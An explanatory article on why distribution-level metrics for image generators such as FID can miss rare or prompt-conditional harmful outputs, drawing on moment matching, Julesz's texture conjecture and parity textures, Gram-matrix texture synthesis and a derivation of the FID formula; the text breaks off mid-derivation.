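# Do distribution-level metrics for generative models miss rare harmful outputs?

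## How generated images are scored, and where a harmful one can be missed

A generative model, or generator, produces new images, text or other data by random sampling. An image generator turns random numbers, and usually a written request (a prompt), into a picture, so the same prompt with different random numbers gives a different picture. To compare generators, researchers commonly use a distribution-level metric, which is a score computed from a large set of generated images and a set of real ones (the reference set). The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). A low FID means that certain averages over the generated images are close to the same averages over the real ones. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes FID as the most popular automated metric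 and says that people often use it without thoroughly assessing its limitations.

A distribution-level score describes a set of images as a whole. A generator may produce one image of abuse among ten thousand harmless ones, and whether that image affects the score depends on how the score is designed.

### Why single outputs have no right answer

A program that labels photographs can be scored one image at a time, because each photograph has a correct label. An image generator cannot be scored this way, because countless pictures fit a request such as "a dog in a park". A reviewer can still reject a dog with five legs, but a bad generator may pass every check of that kind. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives the example of a lookup table that stores the training images and returns them. Every picture looks convincing, but the table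 has learnt nothing beyond those images. A generator that draws only one breed of dog has a related fault called mode dropping, which means failing to produce some kind of content that the reference set contains. Neither fault shows in a single picture, because both are properties of the distribution, which is the full range of possible outputs together with the probability of each. P denotes the distribution that the reference images come from.

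An older criterion, the log-likelihood, measures how much probability a generator assigns to real images that it did not see in training. Theis and colleagues showed that a generator can score well on it while producing mostly noise. Replacing 99 in 100 of a good generator's outputs with noise leaves every real image with at least a hundredth of its former probability, so its log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or about 4.61. That drop is small, because the log-likelihoods of two generators of 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands. By the same arithmetic, if one output in a hundred comes from a harmful source and the rest are as before, the log-likelihood of a real image falls by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Theis and colleagues concluded that a good result on one criterion need not imply a good result on another, and that researchers should evaluate a generator directly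 for the use they intend.

### The procedure in four steps

For many generators nobody can compute the log-likelihood, while anyone can draw samples from them. FID and its relatives therefore work from samples.

1. The tester samples outputs from the generator. A text-to-image generator needs prompts for this, often the captions of a public photograph collection. Heusel and colleagues, whose image generators took no prompts, drew 50,000 images.
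2. A feature extractor, which is a fixed neural network, turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. FID uses Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The features are the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer, shortly before the network assigns a label.
3. The tester condenses the features of all the images into summary statistics, quantities that stand in for many values and discard the rest. For FID these are the mean and the covariance.
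4. The tester computes the same statistics for the reference set and measures the distance between the two, which in FID means one formula that adds a gap between the means to a gap between the covariances.

Studies use different reference sets. Heusel and colleagues used all the training images, while *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), which proposes a generator based on ideas from theoretical physics, compares 10,000 generated images with 10,000 from the training data. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) write that any such metric depends on the generator, the feature extractor, the estimator (the rule that turns features into a distance) and the reference dataset. They add that researchers rarely justify their choice of reference and often inherit it from earlier benchmarks. For a text-to-image generator, the metric also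 depends on the prompts.

### Mean, covariance and distribution

Suppose a feature extractor gave only two numbers per image, one for how grassy the picture is and one for how dog-like. Two images have the features (4, 4) and (6, 6). The mean of each feature is 5, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1 for each. The covariance is the average product of the two deviations, here (−1 × −1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 1. It is positive because the more dog-like image is also the grassier one. If the images were instead (4, 6) and (6, 4), the means and variances would be the same, but the covariance would be −1 because the more dog-like image would be the less grassy one. Covariance can therefore show a change in which features occur together when the separate means and variances do not. With 2,048 features, there are 2,048 variances and about 2.1 million covariances between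 pairs, which together give a lot of information about a set of images.

It is still much less than the distribution. The next example has a single feature and eight images in each set.

| Set | Feature values | Mean | Variance | Share of images at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Generated | 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 8 |

If only pictures of injured dogs reach the value 7, then one in eight generated images shows an injured dog and no reference image does. A metric based on mean and variance still gives a distance of exactly zero between the two sets. Statisticians call it moment matching when two distributions have the same mean, covariance or averages of higher-order products, even if they differ in other ways.

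Heusel and colleagues acknowledged that two distributions are the same only if the averages of a whole family of functions agree, but they kept only the first two moments, the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons". Chen (2026) states in *What FID Hides* that for every distribution with finite, nonzero covariance there is a different one with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between them is zero. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* therefore overstates what FID shows when it explains that a vanishing FID means the two distributions agree.

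In this example, the mean and variance stayed fixed when one image moved to 7 only because some of the others moved as well. A generator that copied the reference distribution perfectly and then mixed in harmful images would normally shift the mean in proportion to their share of the output, though the shift might go unnoticed.

### The harmful share, rare and conditional

The harmful share, written ε, is the fraction of outputs, under stated prompts, that meet a stated definition of harm. Besides the generator, it depends on the prompt distribution, which is the mix of requests the tester samples from, and the detector, which is a classifier or human rule that marks a single output as harmful or not. In symbols, ε is the probability that D(y) = 1, where the prompt t is drawn from the prompt distribution, the generator produces the output y from t, and D is the detector. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich,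 Helff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect image generators, defines its unsafe generation rate this way. If Q is the distribution of the harmful outputs, a generator otherwise identical to the reference has the output distribution (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Counts of harmful images in ImageNet depend heavily on the detector. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found verifiably pornographic images in ImageNet, and voyeuristic photographs taken without the subject's consent. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) gives 61 hand-labelled images of this kind among more than 1.3 million, or about 1 in 21,000. That is a lower bound, because the search began with classes that a model had scored as likely to contain such material. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) describes a general classifier for inappropriate content, which flagged 40,501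 of 1,331,167 ImageNet images, about 3%. Many of these showed objects, and the classes with the most flagged images were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. The classifier also found misogynistic pictures that the hand search had missed. The second count is more than 600 times the first, mainly because the two use different definitions of harm.

The prompt distribution matters as much. A rare output has a low probability under ordinary prompts, while a conditional output is common but only under unusual prompts. For example, one generator might have a 1 in 200,000 chance of producing a harmful image on any ordinary request. Another might be safe on ordinary requests but produce a harmful image half the time when the request has an odd wording, which occurs in one request in 100,000. Over all requests, ε is 1 in 200,000 for both. A tester would need about 600,000 images from the first generator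 for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, but a tester who finds the odd wording for the second has a 99.9% chance of seeing it within ten images.

Real generators show the conditional pattern. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same text-to-image model on image collections in which the unsafe fraction ranged from 0% to 9.6%. Under safe prompts, their main classifier flagged about 1% of outputs regardless of the training data, which they attributed to noise in the classifier. Under adversarial prompts, it flagged 18% to 29%, and the share rose with the unsafe fraction. A substantial portion of their test prompts came from platforms such as Civitai, where hobbyists share image models and prompts, so what is unusual among photo captions may be common among some users.

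### Four ways to miss a harmful output

Scoring can miss a harmful output from the start if the prompts never elicit it. Friedrich and colleagues computed FID by comparing real photographs with images generated from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and measured safety on a separate set of prompts. A harmful output that appears only for certain prompts is therefore unlikely to be among the images FID scores. Better features or statistics would not help, because they can only be applied to images in that set.

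Even with the right prompts, harmful images may make up too small a share of the sample to detect. A generator that reproduced ImageNet's 61 harmful images at their original frequency would produce about two of them in 50,000 outputs, and a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Any that do appear are averaged in with thousands of harmless ones. When Heusel and colleagues replaced some of the pictures in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with pictures from ImageNet, FID rose with each increase in the share replaced. This is good evidence that FID detects foreign images in large amounts, but the smallest share they tested was a quarter of the set.

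The features may also fail to encode what makes the image harmful. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that training for object recognition makes features insensitive to texture, sharpness and other aspects of appearance that people notice. Similarly, a hateful symbol on a T-shirt might barely change the T-shirt's features. The third step would then receive nearly the same list of numbers for the harmful picture as for a harmless one, and no later calculation could separate them.

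Last, the features may differ in ways that the statistics discard, as in the table above. In an experiment by Chen, visual noise optimised to match the mean and covariance of ImageNet features got a better FID than a fresh set of real photographs (24.7 against 58.6).

These problems need different remedies. A larger sample includes more of the rare images but doesn't change the prompts, the features or the statistics. A richer statistic can't distinguish harmful images from harmless ones if their features are the same.

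### Distance from a reference is not harm

Even with these problems fixed, an exact measure of the distance between a generator's distribution and P would not measure harm. Heusel and colleagues started from the premise that a generator should produce data that match the observed data, so whatever the observed data contain is part of the target. With ImageNet as the reference set, a perfect score would go to a generator that reproduced everything in it, including the voyeuristic photographs, at the same frequency. A generator whose developers had removed that content would be further away, if only slightly. Friedrich and colleagues also measured the FID of each of their models against its own training data. It was 4.6 for the model trained on images with the unsafe ones filtered out and 4.9 for the one whose training data were 9.6% unsafe. Both scores were low because FID measured only how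 close each model's images were to its own training data.

Harmless novelty also worsens a generator's FID. *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models* (2025) presents a method for making unusual versions of ordinary objects, such as chairs that do not look like ordinary chairs. The paper measures FID against 100 standard images of the object generated by SDXL and treats a higher score as a success, although a lower score is usually considered better. For comparison, it uses the FID of images of a different object, which the creative images did not exceed. One hundred images is very few for this metric, so the exact values are unreliable, but it makes sense to treat a higher FID as a sign of novelty. A strange chair and a harmful scene absent from the reference set can both raise FID, and the score does not distinguish between them.

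Whether FID improves when the pictures do can even depend on the reference collection. Lee and Pak ran one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with between 15 and 50 refinement steps per image. More steps generally gave better pictures, as judged by ImageReward, a model of human preferences. FID improved along with the pictures when the reference was either of two collections of face photographs, but it got worse when the reference was COCO, ImageNet or Flickr30K, another collection of captioned photographs. With those three varied collections, FID tracked the generator's coverage of the reference more closely than the fidelity of individual images, and coverage can fall while the pictures improve.

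## Texture models: images with equal statistics and different content

Long before anyone scored image generators, vision scientists were looking for the statistics that determine how an image looks. They worked mainly with textures, which are regions of repeated elements that vary somewhat in position, size or colour, such as grass, bark or gravel. Two patches of gravel differ in almost every pixel, yet people see the same material in both, so they must be recognising some summary of the patch. From 1962, the vision researcher Béla Julesz tried to work out what that summary contains. His best-known answer was wrong, and the images that refuted it are still among the clearest examples of equal statistics with different content.

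### Julesz's conjecture

Julesz noticed that people can tell some pairs of textures apart at once and others only by careful inspection. He looked for the reason in the statistics of the pixels, which he ordered by the number of pixels involved. In a black and white image, the first-order statistic is the share of the area that is black. Second-order statistics measure how often two points a given distance and direction apart are both black, with a separate number for each distance and direction. Third-order statistics use the three corners of a triangle in the same way, and higher orders use more points.

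In 1973 Julesz and his co-workers conjectured that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if their first- and second-order statistics are equal. *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture* (Yellott, 1993) recounts that the idea survived many experiments during the 1970s. Some of the evidence came from textures made of letters. Turning every letter A in a texture upside down in place leaves the second-order statistics unchanged, because they depend on pairs of points and a half turn only swaps the two points in each pair. People usually fail to notice the difference at a glance, although anyone can see that a single A is upside down. The conjecture also had a plausible mechanism, since higher-order statistics take more computation and rapid vision presumably has limited capacity.

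Some of the counterexamples came from Julesz's own laboratory. In *Visual discrimination of textures with identical third-order statistics*, Julesz, Gilbert and Victor (1978) presented random textures that match even in their third-order statistics but that people effortlessly tell apart by differences in local "granularity". Diaconis and Freedman described a wider family of such textures in *On the statistics of vision* (1981). Julesz then abandoned the conjecture and proposed, in *Textons, the elements of texture perception, and their interactions* (1981), that people tell textures apart by a few conspicuous local features, which he called textons. Victor et al. (2017) nevertheless count the conjecture among the ideas that still shape the field.

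### The parity texture

The best-known counterexample depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even). A coin toss decides whether each pixel in the first row and first column is black or white. The remaining pixels are then filled in so that every 2×2 block contains an even number of black pixels. Under this rule, the first three pixels of a block determine the fourth. The next table shows a small case, with B for black and W for white.

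| Row | First pixel, from a coin | Whole row | Relation to row 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B W B B | All four pixels come from coins |
| 2 | W | W B W W | Reversed |
| 3 | W | W B W W | Reversed |
| 4 | B | B W B B | Copied |

Every row is either a copy of the first row or its negative. Borders between black and white therefore line up from the top of the image to the bottom, and people see blocks and bars rather than the fine noise of an image in which each pixel gets its own coin toss. In a 50-by-50 image, 99 coin tosses determine all 2,500 pixels.

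Julesz and his co-authors used a recursive argument to prove that the texture's statistics up to third order match those of coin tosses. A shorter proof uses a second recipe for the same texture, in which each column and each row gets one coin toss and a pixel is black if the tosses for its column and row differ. A 2×2 block uses two column tosses and two row tosses, each twice, so it always has an even number of black pixels. Each possible picture comes from exactly two sets of tosses, one the reverse of the other, so all the pictures are equally likely, as they are under the first recipe.

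Among any three different pixels, at least one is alone in its row or its column. If all three share a column, they lie in different rows; otherwise, some column contains exactly one of them. The colour of that pixel depends on a coin that doesn't affect the other two, so it is black half the time whatever their colours. The other two pixels differ in row or column, so by the same reasoning one is black half the time whatever the colour of the other, which is itself black half the time. All eight colourings therefore have probability 1/8, as with independent coin tosses.

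The argument fails for four pixels. Each coin that helps set the corners of a rectangle affects two of them, so the number of black corners is always even. Four pixels set by independent coins include an even number of black pixels only half the time. The two textures therefore first differ in their fourth-order statistics, where the difference is as large as it could be.

Suppose someone compared a generator of parity textures with a reference set of coin-toss pictures, using raw pixels as features. In both distributions each pixel is black half the time and no two pixels are correlated, so the means and covariances match and the true FID is zero. KID, a related metric that also compares third-order averages, would be zero too. Yet a 50-by-50 coin-toss picture has a 1 in 2^2401 chance of satisfying the parity rule. A metric limited to averages of this kind can therefore give a perfect score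 when nearly every output is of the wrong type.

### Single images and ensembles

Yellott objected that these textures do not refute the conjecture, because their statistics are equal only on average over all the pictures a recipe can produce. Two individual pictures have exactly the same third-order statistics only if they are identical apart from a shift in position.

His proof uses the Fourier transform F, which describes a picture f as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its peaks). Second-order statistics give only |F|², which contains the strengths but not the phases. Third-order statistics give the product F(α)F(β)F(−α − β) for every pair of frequencies α and β, which also depends on the phases. If another picture g with transform G has the same products, then the ratio H = G/F satisfies H(α)H(β) = H(α + β) at low frequencies. The only solutions have the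 form H(α) = exp(2πicα) for some constant c, and multiplying F by this factor only shifts the picture by c. In a finite picture, the low frequencies determine all the others, so g must be a shifted copy of f. Yellott and Iverson (1992), in *Uniqueness properties of higher-order autocorrelation functions*, point out that the result does not always hold for infinite pictures.

*Every discrete, finite image is uniquely determined by its dipole histogram* (Chubb and Yellott, 2000) later showed that even second-order statistics determine a finite picture if one counts every combination of colours at the two ends of the needle. The proof is simple for a single row of pixels. The longest needle fits in only one place, so its count gives the colours of the first and last pixels. A needle one pixel shorter fits in two places, starting at the first or second pixel. Subtracting the first pixel's known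 colour from the counts gives the second pixel's colour, and the remaining pixels follow in the same way. Yellott's 1993 paper included pairs of easily distinguished pictures whose second-order statistics match only in their black-to-black counts.

An exact counterexample is therefore impossible for single pictures, and Yellott called the third-order version of the conjecture "true but vacuous". The second-order version is false for practical purposes on either reading, because by 1981 Gagalowicz had constructed pictures that people easily tell apart even though their second-order statistics differ by only about 2%.

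Victor, one of the inventors of the parity textures, replied to Yellott in 1994. They disagreed about whether the conjecture concerns single pictures or ensembles. Yellott argued against ensembles on the grounds that any two pictures can count as samples from one process that produces only those two, or from two separate processes. The same pair would then have equal ensemble statistics under the first description and unequal ones under the second. The usual answer is to consider only ergodic textures, in which an average over one large picture comes close to the average over the ensemble. Parity textures need larger pictures than coin-toss textures do for the two averages to be close. Because 99 coin tosses determine all 2,500 pixels, their statistics vary from picture to picture about five times as much as those of coin-toss pictures of the same size.

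One of Yellott's own observations counts against any theory in which people compare overall third-order statistics. He used the odd texture, in which every 2×2 block has an odd number of black pixels. In samples of 10 by 10 pixels, its statistics are far from those of a texture made by coin tosses, but people can't tell the two textures apart at a glance. In samples of 50 by 50 pixels, the statistics are much closer, and people tell the textures apart easily.

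A distribution-level metric averages over images by design, so the ensemble is the right level of analysis for scoring generators. The parity texture is therefore a valid counterexample for these metrics, whatever its relevance to human vision. Yellott's theorem is little help to someone designing a metric, because statistics that fully determine an image contain the same information as the image and would differ between any two patches of gravel. A useful summary has to discard some information, and the designer has to choose which.

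### Making images from 710 statistics

If a list of statistics captures what people see in a texture, then any image with the same values should look like that texture. Researchers can test a list by making such images. Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) did this in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, using wavelets, which are filters modelled on early stages of human vision. Each filter responds to detail of a certain size and orientation.

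1. Filter a source photograph into 16 bands, for four sizes of detail and four orientations, plus one band for the finest detail and one for the coarsest.
2. Compute 710 statistics from the bands and the pixels, mostly averages over the whole image.
3. Start a new image from random noise, filter it in the same way, adjust the bands until their statistics are closer to those of the source, and put the image back together.
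4. Repeat the third step, usually about 50 times.

The statistics fall into four groups. Portilla and Simoncelli left out each group in turn to see what would go wrong.

| Group | Number | What the statistics help to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness values of the pixels and of blurred versions of the image | 17 | The distribution of light and dark |
| Correlations between nearby points in the blurred versions | 125 | Regular repetition and long-range patterns |
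| Correlations between the strengths of filter responses | 472 | Contrast organised along lines and edges |
| Relative phase of responses at neighbouring sizes | 96 | Shadows and the impression of depth |

They had arrived at this list by trial and error. Starting with correlations alone, they synthesised many textures, sorted the failures by what was visibly missing, and added a statistic that captured the worst fault. The list therefore covers the faults that appeared in their example textures, and this method could not add a statistic for a kind of content that never caused a visible failure in them.

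The method reproduces the appearance of Yellott's pair and of the textures that Julesz and his co-authors used against the conjecture. Correlations between response strengths separate the parity textures best. Each response combines many pixels, and taking its strength is a nonlinear step, so the average product of two strengths depends on more than pairs of pixels. In this case, averages of products could detect the difference once they were computed from better features.

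The statistics still did not capture other differences. A texture of straight bars at all angles came out with curved lines, and one made of ellipses came out with many curves that did not close. Portilla and Simoncelli explain that one synthetic image that looks wrong almost certainly shows that the list of statistics is incomplete, while one that looks right only supports the list, since nobody can inspect every image with the same statistics. Physically different images that an observer, or a model of one, cannot tell apart are called metamers. A later section covers experiments with synthesised scenes that test whether a model's metamers are also metamers for human observers.

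### What happens to a crowd, a face or a page of text

Portilla and Simoncelli also applied their method to images that are not textures, including a photograph of a crowd and one of a face. The results kept the local structure of the originals, including edges, shading and small details, but "in a globally disorganized fashion". The arrangement was lost because an average over the whole image does not record where anything was, and the remaining correlations cover only nearby points at each size of detail.

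They also treated text as a texture. In a related experiment, they kept an original image fixed in the centre and had the method fill in its surroundings, and the border between the real and synthetic parts was barely noticeable. But none of the 710 statistics records which letter follows which, so the method can continue the look of a printed page but not its sentences. A page of threats and a page of recipes in the same typeface would probably have similar statistics. Pictures can also differ in meaning because of their layout. The relative positions of a blade, a hand and a body can determine whether a scene shows a surgeon or an attacker, and averaging over positions removes most of that information.

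### Gram matrices

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge replaced the wavelets with a neural network trained to recognise objects, in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). The network, VGG-19, has many layers, and each layer computes a set of features at every position in the image. For each of several layers they calculated a Gram matrix, which contains the average product of every pair of features. With F_ik for the value of feature i at position k, and M positions, *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) writes it as

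G_ij = (1/M) Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

To make a new texture, the method starts from noise and changes the pixels by gradient descent, taking many small steps in whatever direction reduces the error most. The error is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the new image and those of the source. The standard version uses 176,640 different statistics, most of them from a single layer with 512 features, which has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 different products.

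A Gram matrix discards position because each entry is a sum over all positions in the image, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. Shuffling the network's responses across the image, while keeping each position's full set of features together, would leave every G_ij unchanged. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes images made this way as losing the spatial structure of the source but keeping its conspicuous texture. Some arrangement survives because a feature in a higher layer responds to a whole patch of the image, and whatever lies inside the patch stays together.

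*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports high-quality textures from an untrained network with one layer and random filters, so the good quality of these textures is not evidence that the network's knowledge of objects is responsible. The paper also notes that the Gram matrices act only as soft constraints in practice, since the procedure stops at a close match and seldom reaches an exact one.

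### All the images that satisfy the constraints

A list of statistics and their values defines the set of all images that have those values. A 256-by-256 grey image has 65,536 pixel values, so fixing 710 statistics typically leaves almost 65,000 independent directions in which the image can change without changing those statistics. The set includes the source photograph and its scrambled versions.

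Texture researchers usually want to draw from this set without adding any preference of their own. The formal way to do this is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the most random one that satisfies the constraints. If f_1, …, f_d are the statistics and their averages must equal μ_1, …, μ_d, the solution is

p(x) = exp(−λ_1 f_1(x) − … − λ_d f_d(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and the weights λ take whatever values give the required averages. For a single number with a fixed mean and a fixed mean square, the formula gives the normal distribution. Strictly speaking, it fixes the statistics only on average, so individual images may deviate a little. Wu, Zhu and Liu (2000), in *Equivalence of Julesz Ensembles and FRAME Models*, connected this formula with the set of images that match exactly, which researchers call the Julesz ensemble. As images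 grow without limit, drawing from the formula becomes equivalent to drawing evenly from the set.

A face comes out in pieces because, although the intact face satisfies the constraints, so many more disordered arrangements also satisfy them that an even draw almost never produces the intact one. Portilla and Simoncelli acknowledge that their procedure does not draw evenly, so their results depend on the algorithm as well as the statistics. Uneven sampling matters much more with an image generator, which may strongly favour a few of the images that satisfy the constraints, including some that an even draw would almost never produce. The shared statistics do not show which images it favours.

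### From positions in one image to images in a set

A Gram matrix and the covariance in FID are the same kind of average, taken over different things. Write φ_i(x_m) for the value of feature i in image m, and suppose there are n images. The average product of two features over the images is

S_ij = (1/n) Σ_m φ_i(x_m) φ_j(x_m).

This is the formula for the Gram matrix with images in place of positions. Subtracting the product of the two means, μ_i μ_j, turns S_ij into the covariance. In FID, the pooling layer has already averaged each feature over the positions within an image, so only the average over images remains. Because of this averaging, two images with identical Gram matrices can have things in different positions. Two sets of outputs with identical FID statistics can likewise differ in which combinations of features occur together in a single output, within the limits set by the pairwise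 averages.

FID is stricter than a Gram matrix comparison in one respect, since it compares the means separately. Suppose a single feature has the values 5 and 5 in one image and 1 and 7 in another. The average square is 25 in both cases, so the Gram matrices are equal, but the means are 5 and 4 and the variances are 0 and 9. The survey *Neural Style Transfer* (2017) cites this kind of ambiguity as the main cause of instability in methods that transfer the texture of one picture to another. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) notes that reversing the sign of every feature also leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. FID would detect both changes.

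Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, proved that matching Gram matrices amounts to a kernel comparison. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures how similar two points are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of points uses it to calculate the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. Take k(x, y) = (x·y)², the square of the sum of the products x_i y_i. Multiplied out, this is the sum of x_i x_j y_i y_j over all i and j. Averaging over two points from the same image then gives the sum of the squares of the entries of G, or ‖G‖². If Ĝ is the Gram matrix of the other image, the squared MMD is

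‖G‖² + ‖Ĝ‖² − 2 Σ_ij G_ij Ĝ_ij = ‖G − Ĝ‖²,

which is the squared error that texture synthesis reduces, apart from a constant factor. Li and colleagues concluded that texture matching compares two distributions of features, and they obtained good pictures with other ways of aligning distributions too. The kernel determines which differences can count at all. With the squared kernel, only second-order averages contribute, so no number of additional positions would reveal a difference that lies in the third or fourth order.

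### Images equal for one model and different for another

A texture model from June 2026 offers a direct way to look for such differences. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) learned the statistics from data, whereas earlier researchers chose them by hand or took them from an object-recognition network. They trained on a million small, uniform patches cut from photographs. One network computes 512 statistics from a patch with added noise, and another computes a weight for each statistic from the clean patch and the noise level. The maximum-entropy formula uses the weighted sum of these statistics. The gradient of this sum shows how to change the pixels to make the image more probable, and training adjusts both networks until following the gradient removes the noise. Diffusion models, a type of image generator, learn by removing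 noise in the same way.

The new model uses 512 statistics, compared with 176,640 for the Gatys model, but did about as well or better. Zhao and Simoncelli used each model to make ten new versions of each of 5,640 texture photographs, then compared them with the originals using DreamSim, a network-based measure of how similar two images look to people. Their model did better on 2,398 photographs and the Gatys model on 2,112, with no clear difference on the rest. Of the 599 photographs as uniform as the training patches, the new model did better on 411 and the Gatys model on 118. The two did about equally well on the other photographs, so the new model's advantage is limited to the kind of image it was trained on.

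Scores for the same outputs did not always agree. Zhao and Simoncelli generated samples for a photograph of grass by removing noise step by step. These samples had the worst FID of three methods (221, against 175 and 103) but the best average DreamSim score. DreamSim compares images in pairs, so it cannot measure variety, while FID reflects both variety and quality. By LPIPS, another network-based similarity measure, the Gatys model's grass was closer to a real patch (0.272) than a second real patch was (0.288). An image can evidently score close to a real image on such a measure without being as realistic as one.

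Zhao and Simoncelli also averaged the statistics of two textures and generated images from the result. The Gatys model generally produced a patchwork of the two textures, and their own model produced a uniform texture with intermediate features. An average over positions can be halfway between two values because half of the positions show each texture or because every position is intermediate. Similarly, a small shift in an average over images could come from a few harmful outputs or from a slight change in all the outputs.

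For the most direct comparison, they searched for an image x that matches a real texture x₀ in one model's statistics, so that g(x) = g(x₀), but differs from it as much as possible in the other's, as measured by ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖². They spent 500 steps matching g alone and 4,500 steps increasing the difference in f while keeping g matched, then repeated the search with f and g swapped. In practice, the matched statistics are very close but not identical.

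Images that matched the original on the Gatys model's statistics but differed greatly from it on the new model's were full of harsh, fine-grained noise. The Gatys model has 345 times as many statistics as the new model, more than there are colour values in the 128-by-128 images, yet it hardly constrained the finest detail. The number of statistics is therefore a poor guide to how much they rule out. When Zhao and Simoncelli added one statistic for fine detail to the Gatys model and repeated the test, the noise disappeared, but patches of stripes appeared in some textures and changes of brightness in others. The new model also failed to rule out small, sharply oriented marks that were not in the original in most textures.

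The test finds faults by optimisation, so it shows that such images exist, but not that an ordinary generator would ever produce them. Chen's noise images with a better FID than real photographs have the same limitation. The test also cannot find a difference that neither model's statistics capture, because the optimisation then does not push x in that direction. Looking for harmful content that a metric misses would therefore require a second model whose statistics change when that content appears.

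## How FID is computed, and which different image sets it scores as equal

Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in a paper mainly about training generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network makes images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. This training is unstable, and the researchers needed a way to score the images to show that their method improved it. The usual measure in 2017 was the Inception Score, which is high when the Inception network labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary from image to image. FID uses the same network but, unlike the Inception Score, compares its features for generated and real images. When the researchers added noise to celebrity photographs, blurred them, twisted them or covered parts with black rectangles, FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score tracked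 it much less reliably.

### The formula

Let m and C be the mean and covariance of the generated images' features, and m_w and C_w those of the reference set. Then

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^{1/2}),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Strictly speaking, this is the square of a distance, but researchers usually report the squared value. The calculation has four steps.

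1. Compute the mean and covariance of the 2,048 features for both sets of images.
2. Square the difference between the two means of each feature and add up the results.
3. Multiply C by C_w, find the eigenvalues of the product and add up their square roots. Subtract twice this sum from the total variance of both sets.
4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3.

With a single feature, C and C_w are the variances σ² and σ_w², and the formula becomes (m − m_w)² + (σ − σ_w)². If the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 1 in the reference images, and mean 5.5 and standard deviation 1.2 in the generated images, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

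The grass and dog features from the first section, (4, 4) and (6, 6) in one set and (4, 6) and (6, 4) in the other, differ only in their covariance. The product C C_w is zero in every entry, so the FID is the sum of the two sets' total variances, 2 + 2 = 4.

The formula comes from a more general method, which measures the distance between two distributions by the smallest average squared movement that turns one into the other. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces this method to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet. Mathematicians now call the distance Wasserstein-2. In the grass and dog example, each point has to move 2 units along one feature, so the average squared movement is 4, the same as the FID.

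Dowson and Landau later showed that the formula gives this distance exactly for normal distributions with any number of features. Heusel and colleagues therefore assumed that Inception features are normally distributed. They justified this by the principle of maximum entropy, because the normal distribution has the greatest entropy for a given mean and covariance. The assumption can't be exactly right, because Inception-v3 sets negative values to zero before its last pooling layer, so the features are never negative, while a normal distribution has no lower limit.

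For other distributions, the formula gives only a lower bound on the squared distance, according to a 1990 result by Gelbrich that Wu cites. A low FID therefore doesn't show that two feature distributions are close, though a high FID does show that they are far apart if the samples are large enough for chance to have little effect.

### When the distance is zero

Neither part of the formula can be negative, so FID is zero only if both parts are. The first part is zero only when the means are equal. The second is the smallest sum of squared entries of C^{1/2} − C_w^{1/2}U over all rotations and reflections U. If that sum is zero, then C^{1/2} = C_w^{1/2}U for some U, and multiplying each side by its own transpose gives C = C_w. The true FID, meaning its value with unlimited images, is therefore zero exactly when the means and covariances are equal.

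A fair coin with the values −1 and +1 has mean 0 and variance 1, as does a standard normal variable. The FID between them is therefore zero, although the coin never gives a value between −1 and 1, where the normal variable falls about 68% of the time. The true squared distance is the smallest average squared movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving every positive value of the normal variable to 1 and every negative value to −1 achieves this minimum, which is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40. The averages of the first three powers are the same for both, but the fourth power averages 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal variable.

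Chen uses the same coin to prove the claim, mentioned in the first section, that such a counterpart always exists. If the reference isn't normal, the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance is a counterpart. If it is normal, Chen tosses a separate coin for each independent direction of variation. With 2,048 features, this gives up to 2^2048 different feature vectors, but far fewer are enough.

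### Derivation: 2,049 feature vectors can match any mean and covariance

Suppose d features have mean μ and covariance C in the reference. The following steps produce d + 1 feature vectors that have exactly this mean and covariance when each occurs equally often.

1. Take a square matrix with d + 1 columns, all of length one and at right angles to each other, in which every entry of the first column is 1/√(d + 1). Such a matrix always exists.
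2. Delete the first column and multiply the remaining entries by √(d + 1). The rows u_0, …, u_d are now d + 1 vectors of d numbers each.
3. Check their mean and covariance. Every remaining column is at right angles to a constant column, so it adds up to zero, and the mean of the vectors is zero. The columns are also at right angles to each other, so the vectors have variance 1 in every feature and no correlations.
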